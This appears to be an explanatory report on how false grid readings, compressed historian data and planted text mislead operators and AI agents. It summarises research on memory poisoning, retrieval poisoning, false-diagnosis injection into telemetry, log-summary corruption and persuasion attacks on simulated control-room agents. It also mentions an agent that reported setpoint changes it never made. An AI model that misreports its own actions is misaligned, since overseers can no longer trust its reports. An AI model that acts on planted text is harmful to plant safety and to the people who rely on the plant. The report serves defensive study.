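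Overloads did appear for 8 of the 25 targeted lines and transformers once a particular second line was out of service. Most of these overloads were within 10% of the limit, which would leave some time to respond. One example required control of the meters across more than 800 buses, almost half of the grid. Chu and colleagues conclude that an attacker would also have to cause the outage or wait for one, and that anyone able to cause outages at will has little need for false data.

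This is a strong argument against the idea that a few false readings could easily black out a well-run transmission grid. It is less reassuring for grids under strain, because the synthetic grid had plenty of spare capacity, with no line or transformer above 90% of its limit before the attack. In one simulated attack, the operator's screen showed no problem even though the loss of one line would have pushed another to 112% of its limit. Nothing had failed at that point, but the operator was missing the same warning that MISO lacked in 2003.

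None of these simulations included human operators, so they provide little evidence on whether an operator's experience would make up for a misleading estimate. A sudden shift in demand between towns might look suspicious to someone who knows the area. An AI agent would need comparable information, such as a demand forecast from another source, because the estimate would look normal.

### Forgeries with too little noise

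Some newer attacks use machine learning to generate whole sets of false readings from historical data. The latest work on these attacks found a weakness in them, and the remedy uses the number J that control centres already calculate.

Real readings contain random noise. A program trained to reproduce past readings learns the predictable part well but tends to leave out the noise, which it cannot predict. The false readings then fit the model too well. In the three-meter example, readings of 110.0, 110.0 and 110.0 would give J = 0. Untampered meters with a typical error of 1 MW would produce a J below 0.05 only about one time in 40. The usual test does not flag a J this low because it has only an upper limit.

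Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit on J to the usual test's upper limit. They tried three published kinds of machine-learned attack on AC models with 14 and 118 buses. The median J was 4 to 44 times smaller for the false data than for genuine data. The usual test detected at most 5% of the attacks, about the same as its false alarm rate on genuine data. The test with both limits detected 89% to 99%, with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

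The improvement costs almost nothing because it needs no new meters. But it was less effective when the meter errors did not follow a bell curve or were correlated, and in the worst of these conditions detection fell to 70%. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who adapt to the lower limit. The lower limit also does not help detect the false data that Liu, Ning and Reiter described, because those data leave the residual unchanged.

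### Why distribution grids are more exposed

Most of the research above concerns transmission grids, which carry power over long distances and have many more readings than unknowns. Distribution grids, which deliver power to homes and businesses, have far fewer meters for their size because full coverage would cost too much. *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (Mamudi, Stiasny and Cremer, 2026) uses a standard test network with 15 buses and 28 state variables but only 17 real measurements, too few to determine the state.

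Utilities fill such gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are estimates of demand based on past load profiles or general assumptions. In this example the real meters had typical errors of 0.5% to 5%, while the pseudo-measurements had errors of 10% to 30%. The estimator gives the pseudo-measurements little weight because they are imprecise. If a real reading is false, often only the pseudo-measurements conflict with it, and the estimator can adjust them a lot before J becomes suspiciously large.

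In the three-meter example, raising one reading by 10 MW raised that meter's residual by 6.7 MW, so two-thirds of the false change was visible. For the solar power readings in the 123-bus distribution grid that Xia simulated and later used to test AI agents, the median visible share was 1%. If such a reading is wrong by 100 kW, the estimate moves by almost as much, and only about 1 kW appears in the meter's residual. Engineers call a reading like this nearly critical, meaning that the estimator has almost no other data from which to work out the same quantity. The solar readings also pass through outside cloud services before they reach the operator.

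Accidental errors in the records can pass the checks for the same reason. In Xia's simulations, bad-data tests caught gross errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position. They missed smaller ones, such as a solar unit recorded on the wrong phase or a wrong setting for one inverter, because the estimator resolved the conflict by adjusting the pseudo-measurements.

Pseudo-measurements also let false operational history enter the estimate directly. Mamudi and colleagues simulated demand figures that were consistently too high or too low, as might happen if a utility put customers in the wrong category. When the figures were 30% too low, the range that should have contained the true voltage 68% of the time contained it only 30% of the time. The estimator's reported uncertainty did not change. The diagnostic that the researchers were testing did not detect the error either, because it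 measures how widely the figures scatter, which a constant error does not affect.

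## How can stored history be false, and what do tamper-evident records protect?

A state estimator checks readings as they arrive. An agent that looks up last month's tank level gets a record in which the historian has since dropped some readings, filled in gaps and perhaps accepted corrections. Each of these steps has a sensible purpose, but any of them can accidentally make the record wrong.

### What a historian keeps

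Many historians save space by storing only the readings they need to redraw a curve. The usual method is swinging door compression, described in *Compression testing*, part of AVEVA's historian manual. An engineer sets a tolerance. The software then finds the straight lines from the last stored reading that pass within that tolerance of every reading since. If the next reading falls on one of those lines, the software discards the reading before it. Otherwise it stores that earlier reading and starts again from there.

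For most flows, pressures and levels, AVEVA suggests a tolerance of 1% or 2% of the instrument's span. In the four-metre water tank, 1% is 4 centimetres. Suppose the level rises slightly, falls back, and then jumps to 2.60 metres at minute 5:

| Minute | Sensor reading (m) | Stored? | Level returned later (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | Yes | 2.48 |
| 1 | 2.49 | No | 2.48 |
| 2 | 2.51 | No | 2.48 |
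| 3 | 2.50 | No | 2.48 |
| 4 | 2.48 | Yes | 2.48 |

A later query for the level at minute 2 returns 2.48 metres, which the sensor did not report at that time. The historian interpolates this value from a straight line between two stored readings.

Compression hardly matters for a chart on a screen, but it can matter for calculations. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, compressed three flow records from BP, each with nearly three hours of readings taken every ten seconds. The rebuilt data had a different average and less variation than the originals. The shift in the average was small compared with the normal variation, but engineers often look for a small shift when checking for a leak, and could mistake the effect of compression for a leak. Thornhill and colleagues therefore advise calculating mass balances from the original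 data, which is impossible if the historian has discarded them.

The water tank shows how this could happen. If the rebuilt level is 4 centimetres too high at the start of an hour and 4 centimetres too low at the end, 8 centimetres of water seem to have disappeared, which is 4 cubic metres in a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres.

Compression can also make healthy equipment look faulty. Engineers use a test for nonlinear behaviour to find problems such as sticking valves. Two of the three BP flows showed no nonlinearity before compression, but appeared nonlinear once the software kept fewer than about a third of the readings. An agent working from the compressed data might recommend repairing a valve that works. Thornhill and colleagues propose that analysts use compressed data only if at least a third of the readings remain, and even then with caution. In an archive from another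 company, only 5 of 21 measurements met this limit, and the most heavily compressed had about one reading in 94 left.

Software can detect this kind of compression. Along a straight line, each evenly spaced value is exactly halfway between its neighbours, so yᵢ₊₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁ = 0. If n of N rebuilt values pass this test, the historian stored roughly N − n of them. The method underestimates compression if someone exports the data at longer intervals than the original readings. In one example, an archive that kept one reading in 24 would appear to have kept one in four.

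Storage is much cheaper than it was in 2004, but vendors still offer compression. GE's *Archive Compression* notes that the archive may store fewer samples than it received. Compression could also interfere with the lower limit on J that Liu, Wu and Liu proposed for catching forged grid readings, because genuine readings from a compressed archive may be as unnaturally smooth as forged ones.

### Gaps, late entries and corrections

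Interpolation is riskier when readings are missing. If the tank's sensor loses its connection for an hour, the historian may draw a straight line between the readings before and after the gap, even if the tank nearly overflowed during that hour.

A common standard for exchanging industrial data offers a partial remedy. Under the OPC Foundation's *6 Historical Access specific usage of Services*, a status code can indicate whether the historian stored or interpolated a value, and whether the inputs to a calculated value were good. But an agent that receives only the exported times and values doesn't get this information. The OPC Foundation also lets historians save space by storing a status only when it is bad or changes, so an export that starts after the change could omit the status.

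Some readings arrive late, for example after a remote site loses its connection. AVEVA's software stores them without applying the compression test. If an agent acts at 10:00 and the missing readings arrive at 11:00, an investigator who opens the archive the next day sees data that the agent did not have when it acted.

People also need to correct stored values, such as a month of readings from a badly calibrated meter. According to AVEVA's *Edit an archived event value*, the software marks an edited value as substituted. A user cannot change the time of an entry but can add a new entry for another time. The software also keeps an audit record, which in AVEVA's example shows both the old value, 150, and the new one, 159. An agent that retrieves only the current value would get 159 and might not know that anyone had changed it. The correction could also be wrong, or leave the old error in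 totals calculated earlier.

### Records that lose their meaning

Labels and scales can go out of date. Suppose the historian stores levels as percentages, and technicians replace the tank's four-metre sensor with one that covers five metres. Water at 2.48 metres reads 62% on the old sensor and about 50% on the new one. If nobody records the change of scale, the chart seems to show that the water dropped by half a metre.

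An agent's saved notes can also lose their context when software merges them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which merging kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a contractor's unapproved suggestion could later be retrieved as established practice. Storing each note with a label showing its authority eliminated the unauthorized actions that resulted from the missing limits.

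Such errors spread because many people and programs read the same records. Data historians at individual sites often feed a larger historian used by engineers and business staff, so one wrong entry can end up in the monthly report, the maintenance plan and the agent's answer.

### What public guidance says about historians

Business users want plant data, so a historian often has connections beyond the control network. MITRE's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a US non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, describes these connections and the kinds of attack that apply to historians. These include misuse of legitimate accounts, weak credentials, flaws in remote services, interception of communications, suppression of alarms and destruction of data. MITRE's older *Data Historian Compromise*, since retired, treats the historian mainly as a way into the control system and a source of information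 about it.

Neither entry lists the quiet alteration of stored measurements as a separate technique. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, comes closer by telling operators to prevent unauthorized changes to data in storage and in transit. It also warns that badly configured automatic links between a historian and other databases could allow someone to manipulate data. Most industrial communication protocols have no built-in integrity checks, so a value can also change before it reaches the historian.

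But the guide mentions historical production data mainly as an example of sensitive or proprietary information, which suggests that it focuses more on theft than on bad decisions caused by false records. That second risk deserves more attention if an agent acts on what it retrieves.

The guidance on AI in industrial systems from CISA and its partner agencies tells operators to control who can view or modify data and to log the AI system's inputs and outputs. It also warns that collecting operational data in one place could help an attacker plan a more targeted attack.

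### Access control and one-way transfer

Access control limits who can change a record. When it works, it shows that a change came through an account with permission, but not that the account's owner made the change or that the change was correct. At Texas City, for example, the supervisor who initialled unfinished checks was authorized to sign the form.

A one-way gateway lets data leave a network but lets nothing back in. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out to AI systems this way, through staging areas where operators can audit the transfer, so that the AI systems have no permanent path into the plant.

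A gateway's location determines what it protects. In NIST's example, a gateway between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue Model may protect the controllers and operators' screens from an attack at higher levels. But the historian is usually at level 3, on the exposed side. Moving the gateway above the historian would protect the original records from the business network, but not the exported copy that an agent reads on that network. In either position, the gateway lets through false readings from below as well as true ones.

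### Signed measurements

A digest is a short string of characters that software calculates from a record. Changing even one digit of the record changes the digest, and with a good method nobody can feasibly construct another record with the same digest. To sign a reading, a device combines the reading's digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A valid signature proves that a person or device with the secret key signed this exact record and that the record has not changed since, but not that the sensor was right. The transmitter at Texas City could have validly signed its reading of 78% while the tower held 48 metres of liquid.

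What a signature protects also depends on which device signs. If the water tank's controller signs the raw integer 2,540, the signature stays valid even when someone converts the integer to metres using the wrong tank height. If the historian signs the converted value of 2.48 metres, the signature doesn't cover anything that happened before the value reached the historian. When the historian compresses data and later interpolates a value, that value has no signature from the instrument. The historian could sign its calculation, but that would prove only that the historian produced the number.

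A message authentication code is similar to a digital signature, but the sender and receiver share one secret key. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense accepts either method for detecting forged messages in its mitigation advice. A signature is better evidence for old records, because a historian that shares the sender's key could have produced the authentication codes itself.

Signing has practical drawbacks. NIST warns that cryptography can delay messages and slow down equipment, and that replacing keys at many remote sites can be expensive. Many sensors and valves cannot authenticate themselves. The controller could sign instead, but the connection from the sensor to the controller would remain unprotected.

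### Logs that reveal changes

Signing each entry separately does not reveal whether someone has deleted one. A hash-chained log addresses this by including the previous digest in each new one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ | rₜ)

Here rₜ is the new entry, hₜ₋₁ is the previous digest, and H is the function that calculates a digest from both. If someone changes entry 200 in a log of 500 entries, the correct digests for entries 200 to 500 all change. Rafy's program for checking grid commands records its decisions this way.

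Someone who controls the entire log could change an entry and recalculate all the later digests. To detect this, an auditor needs a checkpoint, a copy of a recent digest that the log's controller cannot alter. A trusted copy of digest 500 is enough to check the first 500 entries. Entries added after the last checkpoint lack this protection, so a plant that saves a checkpoint once a day could lose up to a day of reliable history.

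An append-only log still allows corrections. An engineer who finds a wrong value adds a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain. Keeping both would also help an investigator determine what an agent could see at a given time, provided the log records when each entry arrived.

Even an intact chain may contain false entries or omit events that nobody logged. The agent at the Korean test plant that reported five setpoint changes it had not made could have written all five into a chained log. Shah and Kathrotia assign the logging to the software around the model, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Their records include the source and digest of each retrieved item and the approval under which the agent acted. In tests on 240 multi-step runs with deliberately introduced faults, the records helped locate the causes and revealed violations that ordinary logs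 missed. The simplest checks took microseconds.

With such records, a utility could establish which data its AI system had used. The source labels must also come from the software that fetched the material. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line defeated a simpler provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

The design assumes that nobody has compromised the logging software and that the operator cannot rewrite the stored records. Both assumptions may fail in a plant where one administrator manages the historian, the log and the backups. Keeping the checkpoints with another organisation would be a cheap improvement.

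### Copies held elsewhere

A saved digest can reveal that a record has changed, but the plant needs a copy to restore the original. NIST recommends several layers of backup from different times, including recent local copies for quick restores and more secure ones for recovery after a major attack.

If the historian's current record differs from an older backup, the cause could be a legitimate correction, a late reading or tampering. The comparison alone does not establish which version is right. The audit record of edits can help if it is reliable.

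If a record matches its backup, it probably has not changed since the backup was made, provided that nobody could have altered both. But a false reading that entered the historian on Monday will also be in Tuesday's backup. Automatic copying is particularly weak protection against later changes if each edit overwrites the old copy. The separate copy should keep earlier versions, under accounts that the historian's administrators do not control.

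### Replayed readings

In a replay attack, an attacker records genuine readings and later presents them as current. NIST warns that this is possible with field devices that cannot authenticate themselves. Stuxnet's false displays of normal operation are the famous example. Replayed readings can be hard to recognize because they were once true, so they contain real noise and may satisfy every physical balance. The signature on an old reading also remains valid, so the device must sign the time or a running count along with the value, and the receiver must check that time or count.

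Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed the defence now known as physical watermarking in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). They studied a mathematical model of a steadily running process whose controller used a standard residual test. Under certain conditions, the test eventually raised alarms on replayed data no more often than on genuine data. To expose replays, they added a small random signal to the controller's commands. Replayed readings should then be detectable because they show the effect of an old signal instead of the current one.

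Suppose a controller makes tiny random changes to a pump's speed. Software multiplies each expected change in flow by the measured deviation, then averages the results. With live data the average is positive, and with replayed data it should be close to zero. If the expected changes are typically a fifth as large as the meter's random noise, about 225 independent readings are enough to separate the two cases by three standard errors. At one reading every ten seconds, that takes about 38 minutes.

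The signal also disturbs the process. In Mo and Sinopoli's model, the resulting loss in control performance is proportional to the signal's variance. Halving the size of the pump changes would cut that loss to a quarter but lengthen detection in this example to two and a half hours. An operator who needs to detect replay within minutes would have to accept larger disturbances and perhaps more wear on real equipment.

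The method is much less useful for old records. It cannot check data from before the plant began adding the signal. For later data, the auditor needs a trustworthy record of the signal and readings detailed enough to show its effect. A historian with a tolerance of 1% or 2% might discard the small changes that the test depends on. Even if the trace survives, it shows only that the meter was responding to the process at the time, which a badly calibrated meter would also do. The method cannot check shift logs or work orders because they cannot carry the signal.

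## What have experiments on poisoned retrieval and telemetry shown?

An agent that retrieves a false shift log or saved note may have little to judge it by except its content. Since 2024, security researchers have planted false or hostile text where language models would retrieve it and measured how often it misled the models. Success rates range from zero to almost 100%, depending heavily on whether the text reads like an order or like ordinary information, and on how the software around the model stores and retrieves it.

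### Poisoned documents

The early experiments used models that answered questions from a collection of documents. The best-known result comes from *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024). The attacker chose a question and a wrong answer, then added texts to the collection without access to the inner workings of the search software. In one test, five planted texts per question, among about 2.68 million genuine ones, produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

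The size of the collection gave little protection because the search returned only the few texts closest to the question. A planted text only had to rank above the genuine texts on the same subject. The same would be true of a false note about one pump in a large maintenance archive.

Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including paraphrasing and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but none was sufficient. With five planted texts, the model may have received few or no genuine ones. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later showed that a single planted text per question could mislead models, so an attacker doesn't need to displace the genuine texts. Defences that take a vote over the retrieved passages depend on the genuine ones outnumbering the planted ones.

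These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models tested were several generations behind those of late 2026, and they only answered questions. When an agent also keeps notes and takes actions, there are more points at which a false record can cause harm, but also more at which it can fail to have any effect.

### How a false record gets into an agent's memory

A false record affects a later decision only if the agent stores it, retrieves it when a relevant task comes up, and then uses it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 51% of the time. The success rate for one step can therefore make the attack look much more dangerous than it is.

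In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) measured retrieval by a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent saved descriptions of past successes and looked them up when it faced a similar task. The attacker could not edit this memory directly but could supply a document that the agent would read and act on. The resulting memory held 100 sound records and 10 that presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step, as proven practice.

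Of the 48 records the agent retrieved on 12 ordinary tasks, 23 were poisoned, compared with about four expected from random selection. Srivastava and He had worded the poisoned records to resemble common requests. The agent also combined the results of a keyword search and a search by meaning, so a record only had to rank highly in one of them to be retrieved.

They write that the agent then adopted the shortcuts, but they report only counts of retrieved records. They also proposed two defences without testing them. In the first, the agent would sign each experience after its environment confirmed the success, and later ignore unsigned records. The second would lower the rank of any record that broke safety rules. Signing should keep out records planted by an outsider, but it would stop an agent's own false reports only if something other than the agent had to confirm each success.

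In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called MPBench to measure whether agents stored planted text and whether they later used it. They tested two general-purpose agents, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, in 3,240 cases involving tasks such as reading email, browsing the web and handling files. The attacker could plant text in material the agents read but had no access to their memory or instructions.

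The average attack success rate was 50.46%, but this is the rate at which planted content reached the memory. To measure its effect, the researchers started a new session and made a related request. Where the agent had stored the content, it influenced the answer or action in 41.05% of cases on average. The two agents differed greatly:

| Planted text | Selective agent: stored | Selective agent: used once stored | Permissive agent: stored | Permissive agent: used once stored |
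|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Average of all types tested | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for the selective agent and 43% for the permissive one. For a false record of a past success, the closest match to a misleading maintenance log, the rates are about 4% and 26%.

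Both agents used the same model, so the difference came from the software around it. The permissive agent had looser rules about what to save and loaded its saved notes automatically at the start of each session. The selective agent saw its notes only if it chose to search for them. Its reluctance to search kept out false warnings, whereas in Joo and Kim's tests a similar reluctance kept true warnings from the models.

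Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed for injected instructions. The best one caught 84% of attacks that contained recognizable signs of manipulation, but only 42.5% of those that read like legitimate content. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. They recommend tighter rules on what an agent may save and a record of where each entry came from. They didn't test either as an added defence, although the selective agent's results suggest that tighter rules would help.

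The benchmark tested only one model. In many cases, the planted text appeared next to the user's request, labelled as untrusted outside data, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool. The label might have made the agents more careful.

### False facts in plain words

An attack on office assistants gives stronger evidence that wording matters. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five agent designs with long-term memory on four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attacker could only send messages to the user. The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%.

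A detector built on GPT-5.4-mini detected 85% of the planted content that gave instructions, but 6% of the content that described false facts or made polite requests. A second detector, a model trained to find injected instructions, detected none of either kind.

Torres and colleagues built a defence that screens each memory before the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. They report that it greatly reduced the attack's success while preserving the agents' usefulness. But the details matter for plant data. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a language model scores each candidate memory, and the software calculates its risk as

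V = t × (1 − o)

where o is how identifiable the source is and t is the type of content. An instruction has a t of 1 and a fact has a t of 0, so the risk score of a plain fact is zero whatever its source. A false tank level would count as a fact. The strictest level also asks whether a memory is verifiable and whether it contradicts others, which are more useful questions to ask about a measurement.

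### Where different memories stop an attack

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted text through all the steps. Their main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna, a much newer model than GPT-4o, with five memory systems. The agents worked through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker's only action was to add text once to the result of one tool. The table shows the tests in which every task in a sequence came from the same field.

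| How the memory is organized | Stored (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Acted on (share of later tasks) | Acted on after the researchers refined the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graph of facts and relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Layers, with a core that is always loaded | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
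| Facts linked to full episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

The system that extracts facts stopped many attacks at storage, probably because extraction dropped some of the planted text. The graph of facts stored nearly all of the planted text but returned it much less often. In one run the researchers examined, the graph held the complete text, but the search returned facts that left it out. In most systems, the agent acted on the planted text in only about a quarter of the tasks for which it retrieved that text.

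These rates are much lower than the 60% that Torres and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Torres and colleagues used later requests about the exact subject of the planted text, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks came from several fields. Under these conditions, the agents acted on the planted text in 0% to 5% of later tasks. The planted text was retrieved less often because it competed with more stored text. But each run contained a long sequence of tasks, so with the most vulnerable system the agent still acted on the planted text at least once in 45% of runs. Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

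They also found that an agent that acted on planted text sometimes saved a new note about what it had done, and a later search could return both the planted text and the new note. In the tests with unrefined text, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained planted material included entries the agent had later added or rewritten. A plant agent that followed a false precedent would similarly leave a true record of doing so. If nothing went wrong that time, the record would seem to confirm the precedent, much as the earlier startups at Texas City made overfilling the tower seem normal.

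### False diagnoses in software operations

Agents that manage software services do work more like a plant agent's. They read telemetry, look for the cause of a fault and recommend or carry out a repair. Their telemetry consists of event logs, performance measurements and traces of how requests moved through the system.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested whether an outsider could mislead such agents. They ran two agent designs on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and had them manage a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service in a test environment. The attacker knew nothing about the agent and could use each service only as a member of the public would. But software often copies part of what users submit into its error records, which agents read.

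The planted text paired a plausible but false explanation for a fault with a harmful repair that seemed to follow from it. The agents recommended or carried out that repair in 90% of 180 trials (96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1). Another model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its judgments.

The researchers tried ten common kinds of injected instructions in the setting where the agents had been easiest to mislead, and none worked. The agent recognized the text as malicious in 53.6% of these trials and ignored it in most of the others. The false diagnosis probably worked better because it supplied the cause and the repair that the agent was looking for.

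The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of a program running on the system and added it to the explanation, although the planted text had not mentioned it. A human reviewer would have seen a correct technical detail supporting a false conclusion. This is a particular concern where plant operators must approve the agent's recommendation.

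The attack also worked when no alarm had alerted the agent. During scheduled inspections, the agent chose the harmful repair in 11 of 15 trials with GPT-4.1. Of three detectors for injected instructions, two missed every attack and the third caught 15%.

### Removing outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues then built AIOpsShield, a defence that doesn't need to recognize an attack. Before deploying the agent, the defender sends a harmless marker through the service's inputs and finds every place it appears in the telemetry, because those places can contain outsiders' text. Software then makes a template for each kind of record. During operation, it replaces the outsiders' text with a neutral label such as "User#12" before the agent reads the record.

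The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user caused 50 errors. Human investigators can still read the original record. With the defence in place, none of the attacks succeeded. On 12 ordinary repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded 18 times without the defence and 17 times with it.

These results are excellent, but they depend on the structure of software telemetry. The defender must find every place where outsiders' text can appear, and the records must be regular enough for a template to match. The defence also does not protect against an attacker who can alter other sources or the agent's tools.

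GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were old models by late 2026. GPT-4.1 resisted better than GPT-4o, so newer models may do better still. The memory experiments are a reason for caution, because GPT-5.6-Luna still followed unrefined planted text in 21% to 25% of the tasks in which the text first appeared. Those experiments used a different attack and different tasks, so we can't infer from that rate how a new model would handle a false diagnosis.

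### Misleading summaries

Security teams also use language models to read logs, and attackers write part of those logs because their actions are recorded there. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and artificial logs, 120 of them malicious in each condition. The model had to classify each event, summarize it or recommend a response.

False claims of authority made the model classify an attack as harmless in 68% of cases when there was no defence, whereas direct orders to ignore previous instructions never did. Summaries were even more vulnerable, and text that imitated the structure of the log corrupted 96% of them. The model usually left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, without explicitly calling the event harmless. A monitor that looked only for wrong classifications would have missed nearly all of these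 failures.

The strongest defence combined an instruction to treat log fields as untrusted data with a limit on output to a few fixed choices. It reduced the average attack success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%, but its effect was uneven, and 38% of the summaries still failed against text that imitated the log. An agent that summarizes a shift for the next crew could fail in the same way, by leaving out an important entry.

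Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier publications. It predicted that direct orders would succeed in 92% of classifications, but the real rate was zero. Simulations with assumed failure rates, such as Rafy's tests of grid commands, may therefore poorly predict how a current model behaves.

### Talking a control room into an accident

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated nuclear plant. Five agents divided the work as a real control-room crew would, with a senior operator in command and a safety adviser reviewing decisions. The attacker sent up to ten messages per session, posing as, for example, a regulator, a manager or an equipment vendor. An attack counted as successful only if the simulator registered the loss of one of six critical safety functions, such as cooling the reactor core.

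The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against teams running on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. In a larger set of trials, the attacking program wrote new messages in response to each team. The plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with the GPT-5.4-mini team and 37.5% with the Claude Haiku 4.5 team. The results from recorded attacks therefore probably understate what an attacker who adapts could do.

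Additional safeguards had mixed effects. Ten layers of rules, such as a requirement to cite a procedure, reduced the average attack success rate against GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1% to 20.2%. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, going from 36.4% to 38.5%. With the rules in place and the plant running normally, adding the safety adviser cut the rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 43.1%, though with 72 sessions in each setting, this could be chance. A safety adviser built on a language model can itself be persuaded, which may also explain the rise. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests based on false authority that the GPT adviser vetoed.

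The models mostly failed on different attacks. Fifty of the 149 sessions defeated at least one team, but none defeated all four. In principle, requiring all four models to approve an action would have stopped every recorded attack. Lee and colleagues call this an upper bound, since a real attacker could adapt to the panel and the models would sometimes disagree about safe actions too. The panel would also help less against false history, because all four models would read the same wrong value.

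In NRT-Bench, the attacker could send messages but could not change the simulated plant's state or its instrument readings, so the agents always had true readings to check a false claim against. The results show how often messages could persuade the agents not to use those readings properly, not how the agents would behave if the readings were false. The plant is also a simplified text simulation, so the percentages do not predict accident rates at a real reactor.

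### Which results apply to plant measurements?

The results apply most directly to a plant's written records. A maintenance log can contain a false diagnosis or a false account of a successful repair, and an agent looking for a cause has the same reason to accept it as the agents that managed software services had. The defence that worked so well for those agents would be harder to use in a plant. Repairing a website rarely requires text written by outsiders, but a technician's note may be the only warning that a sensor reads high. Removing all such notes would protect the agent from false ones but also deprive it of true warnings.

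None of these experiments changed only a measurement. A false measurement would probably pass through the three steps more easily than planted text does. A historian stores readings automatically, so no agent has to decide to save them. A search for the tank level at 10:00 returns the reading for 10:00, however many other readings the archive holds. An agent that has to say whether the tank has room for more water can hardly ignore the level.

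Detectors of hostile text do not help when the manipulated data is only a number. AIOpsShield replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels, but doing the same to a number would remove the information that the agent needs.

In other respects a false number is a weaker tool for an attacker. In most of these experiments, the attacker only had to write something that an agent would read. Deliberately changing a reading requires control of an instrument, a service that carries its data or an account that can edit the archive, though readings can also be wrong because of honest errors. A number also can't describe an action for the agent to take. A false tank level can lead an agent to approve a request for more water, but it can't get the agent to install a program or send a file to a stranger.

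The success rates for planted text are therefore a poor estimate of the risk from false measurements, which could be higher or lower. Experiments that give agents falsified grid data, as Xia's do, provide a better estimate. Measurements also have to be consistent with one another in ways that written explanations do not. A false account of why a pump failed may contradict nothing else in the archive, but a false tank level has to match the amount of water that flowed in and out.

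## How does a mass balance expose a false record?

The change in the volume of water in a tank must equal inflow minus outflow, so a false level record usually conflicts with the flow records for the same period. Finding the conflict takes two subtractions. It is harder to decide how large a conflict must be to suggest a false record, and which record to doubt.

### One tank for one hour

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 20 m². In one hour, 50 m³ of water enters and 44 m³ leaves, so the tank should gain 6 m³ and its level should rise by 0.30 metres. If the level record shows that rise, the balance closes. If an agent instead retrieves a record in which the level stayed flat, 6 m³ of water is unaccounted for.

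Meters are never exact, so even honest records leave a small gap. Assume that each flow meter has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1%, which is 0.50 m³ for the inflow and 0.44 m³ for the outflow. A level reading has a typical error of 5 mm, or 0.10 m³, and the calculation uses two of them, one from the start of the hour and one from the end. If the errors are unrelated, their squares add up, and the standard deviation of the gap is

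√(0.50² + 0.44² + 0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.68 m³

The missing 6 m³ is nearly nine standard deviations, which random error in untampered meters would essentially never produce. A gap of 1 m³ is only 1.5 standard deviations, and random error alone would produce one at least that large in about one hour in seven.

An operator who sets the alarm at three standard deviations, or about 2 m³, would get roughly 24 false alarms a year from a tank checked every hour, but the check would miss most false level changes of less than 10 cm in an hour.

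Meters don't always meet the specifications on their data sheets, so engineers may prefer to set the limit from past records. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, used balances to screen records from water test plants before training an attack detector on them. They set the limit at 1.5 times the gap that clean records exceeded only 0.1% of the time. This works only if the records used to set the limit really are clean.

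A mass balance for water can use volume instead of mass because water's density hardly changes. This would not have worked at Texas City, where the liquid expanded.

### Small gaps over a long time

A gap of 1 m³ in one hour is weak evidence of a false record. If the gap recurs every hour, it adds up to 24 m³ in a day, which might be stronger evidence, depending on what kind of errors the meters make.

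If the flow meters' errors are random and independent from hour to hour, they partly cancel. The standard deviation for the day is then about 3.3 m³, and the missing water is about seven standard deviations. If the errors are fixed, as when a meter is slightly miscalibrated, they add up as fast as the missing water does. The standard deviation for the day is then 16 m³, and the missing water stays at 1.5 standard deviations however long the operator waits.

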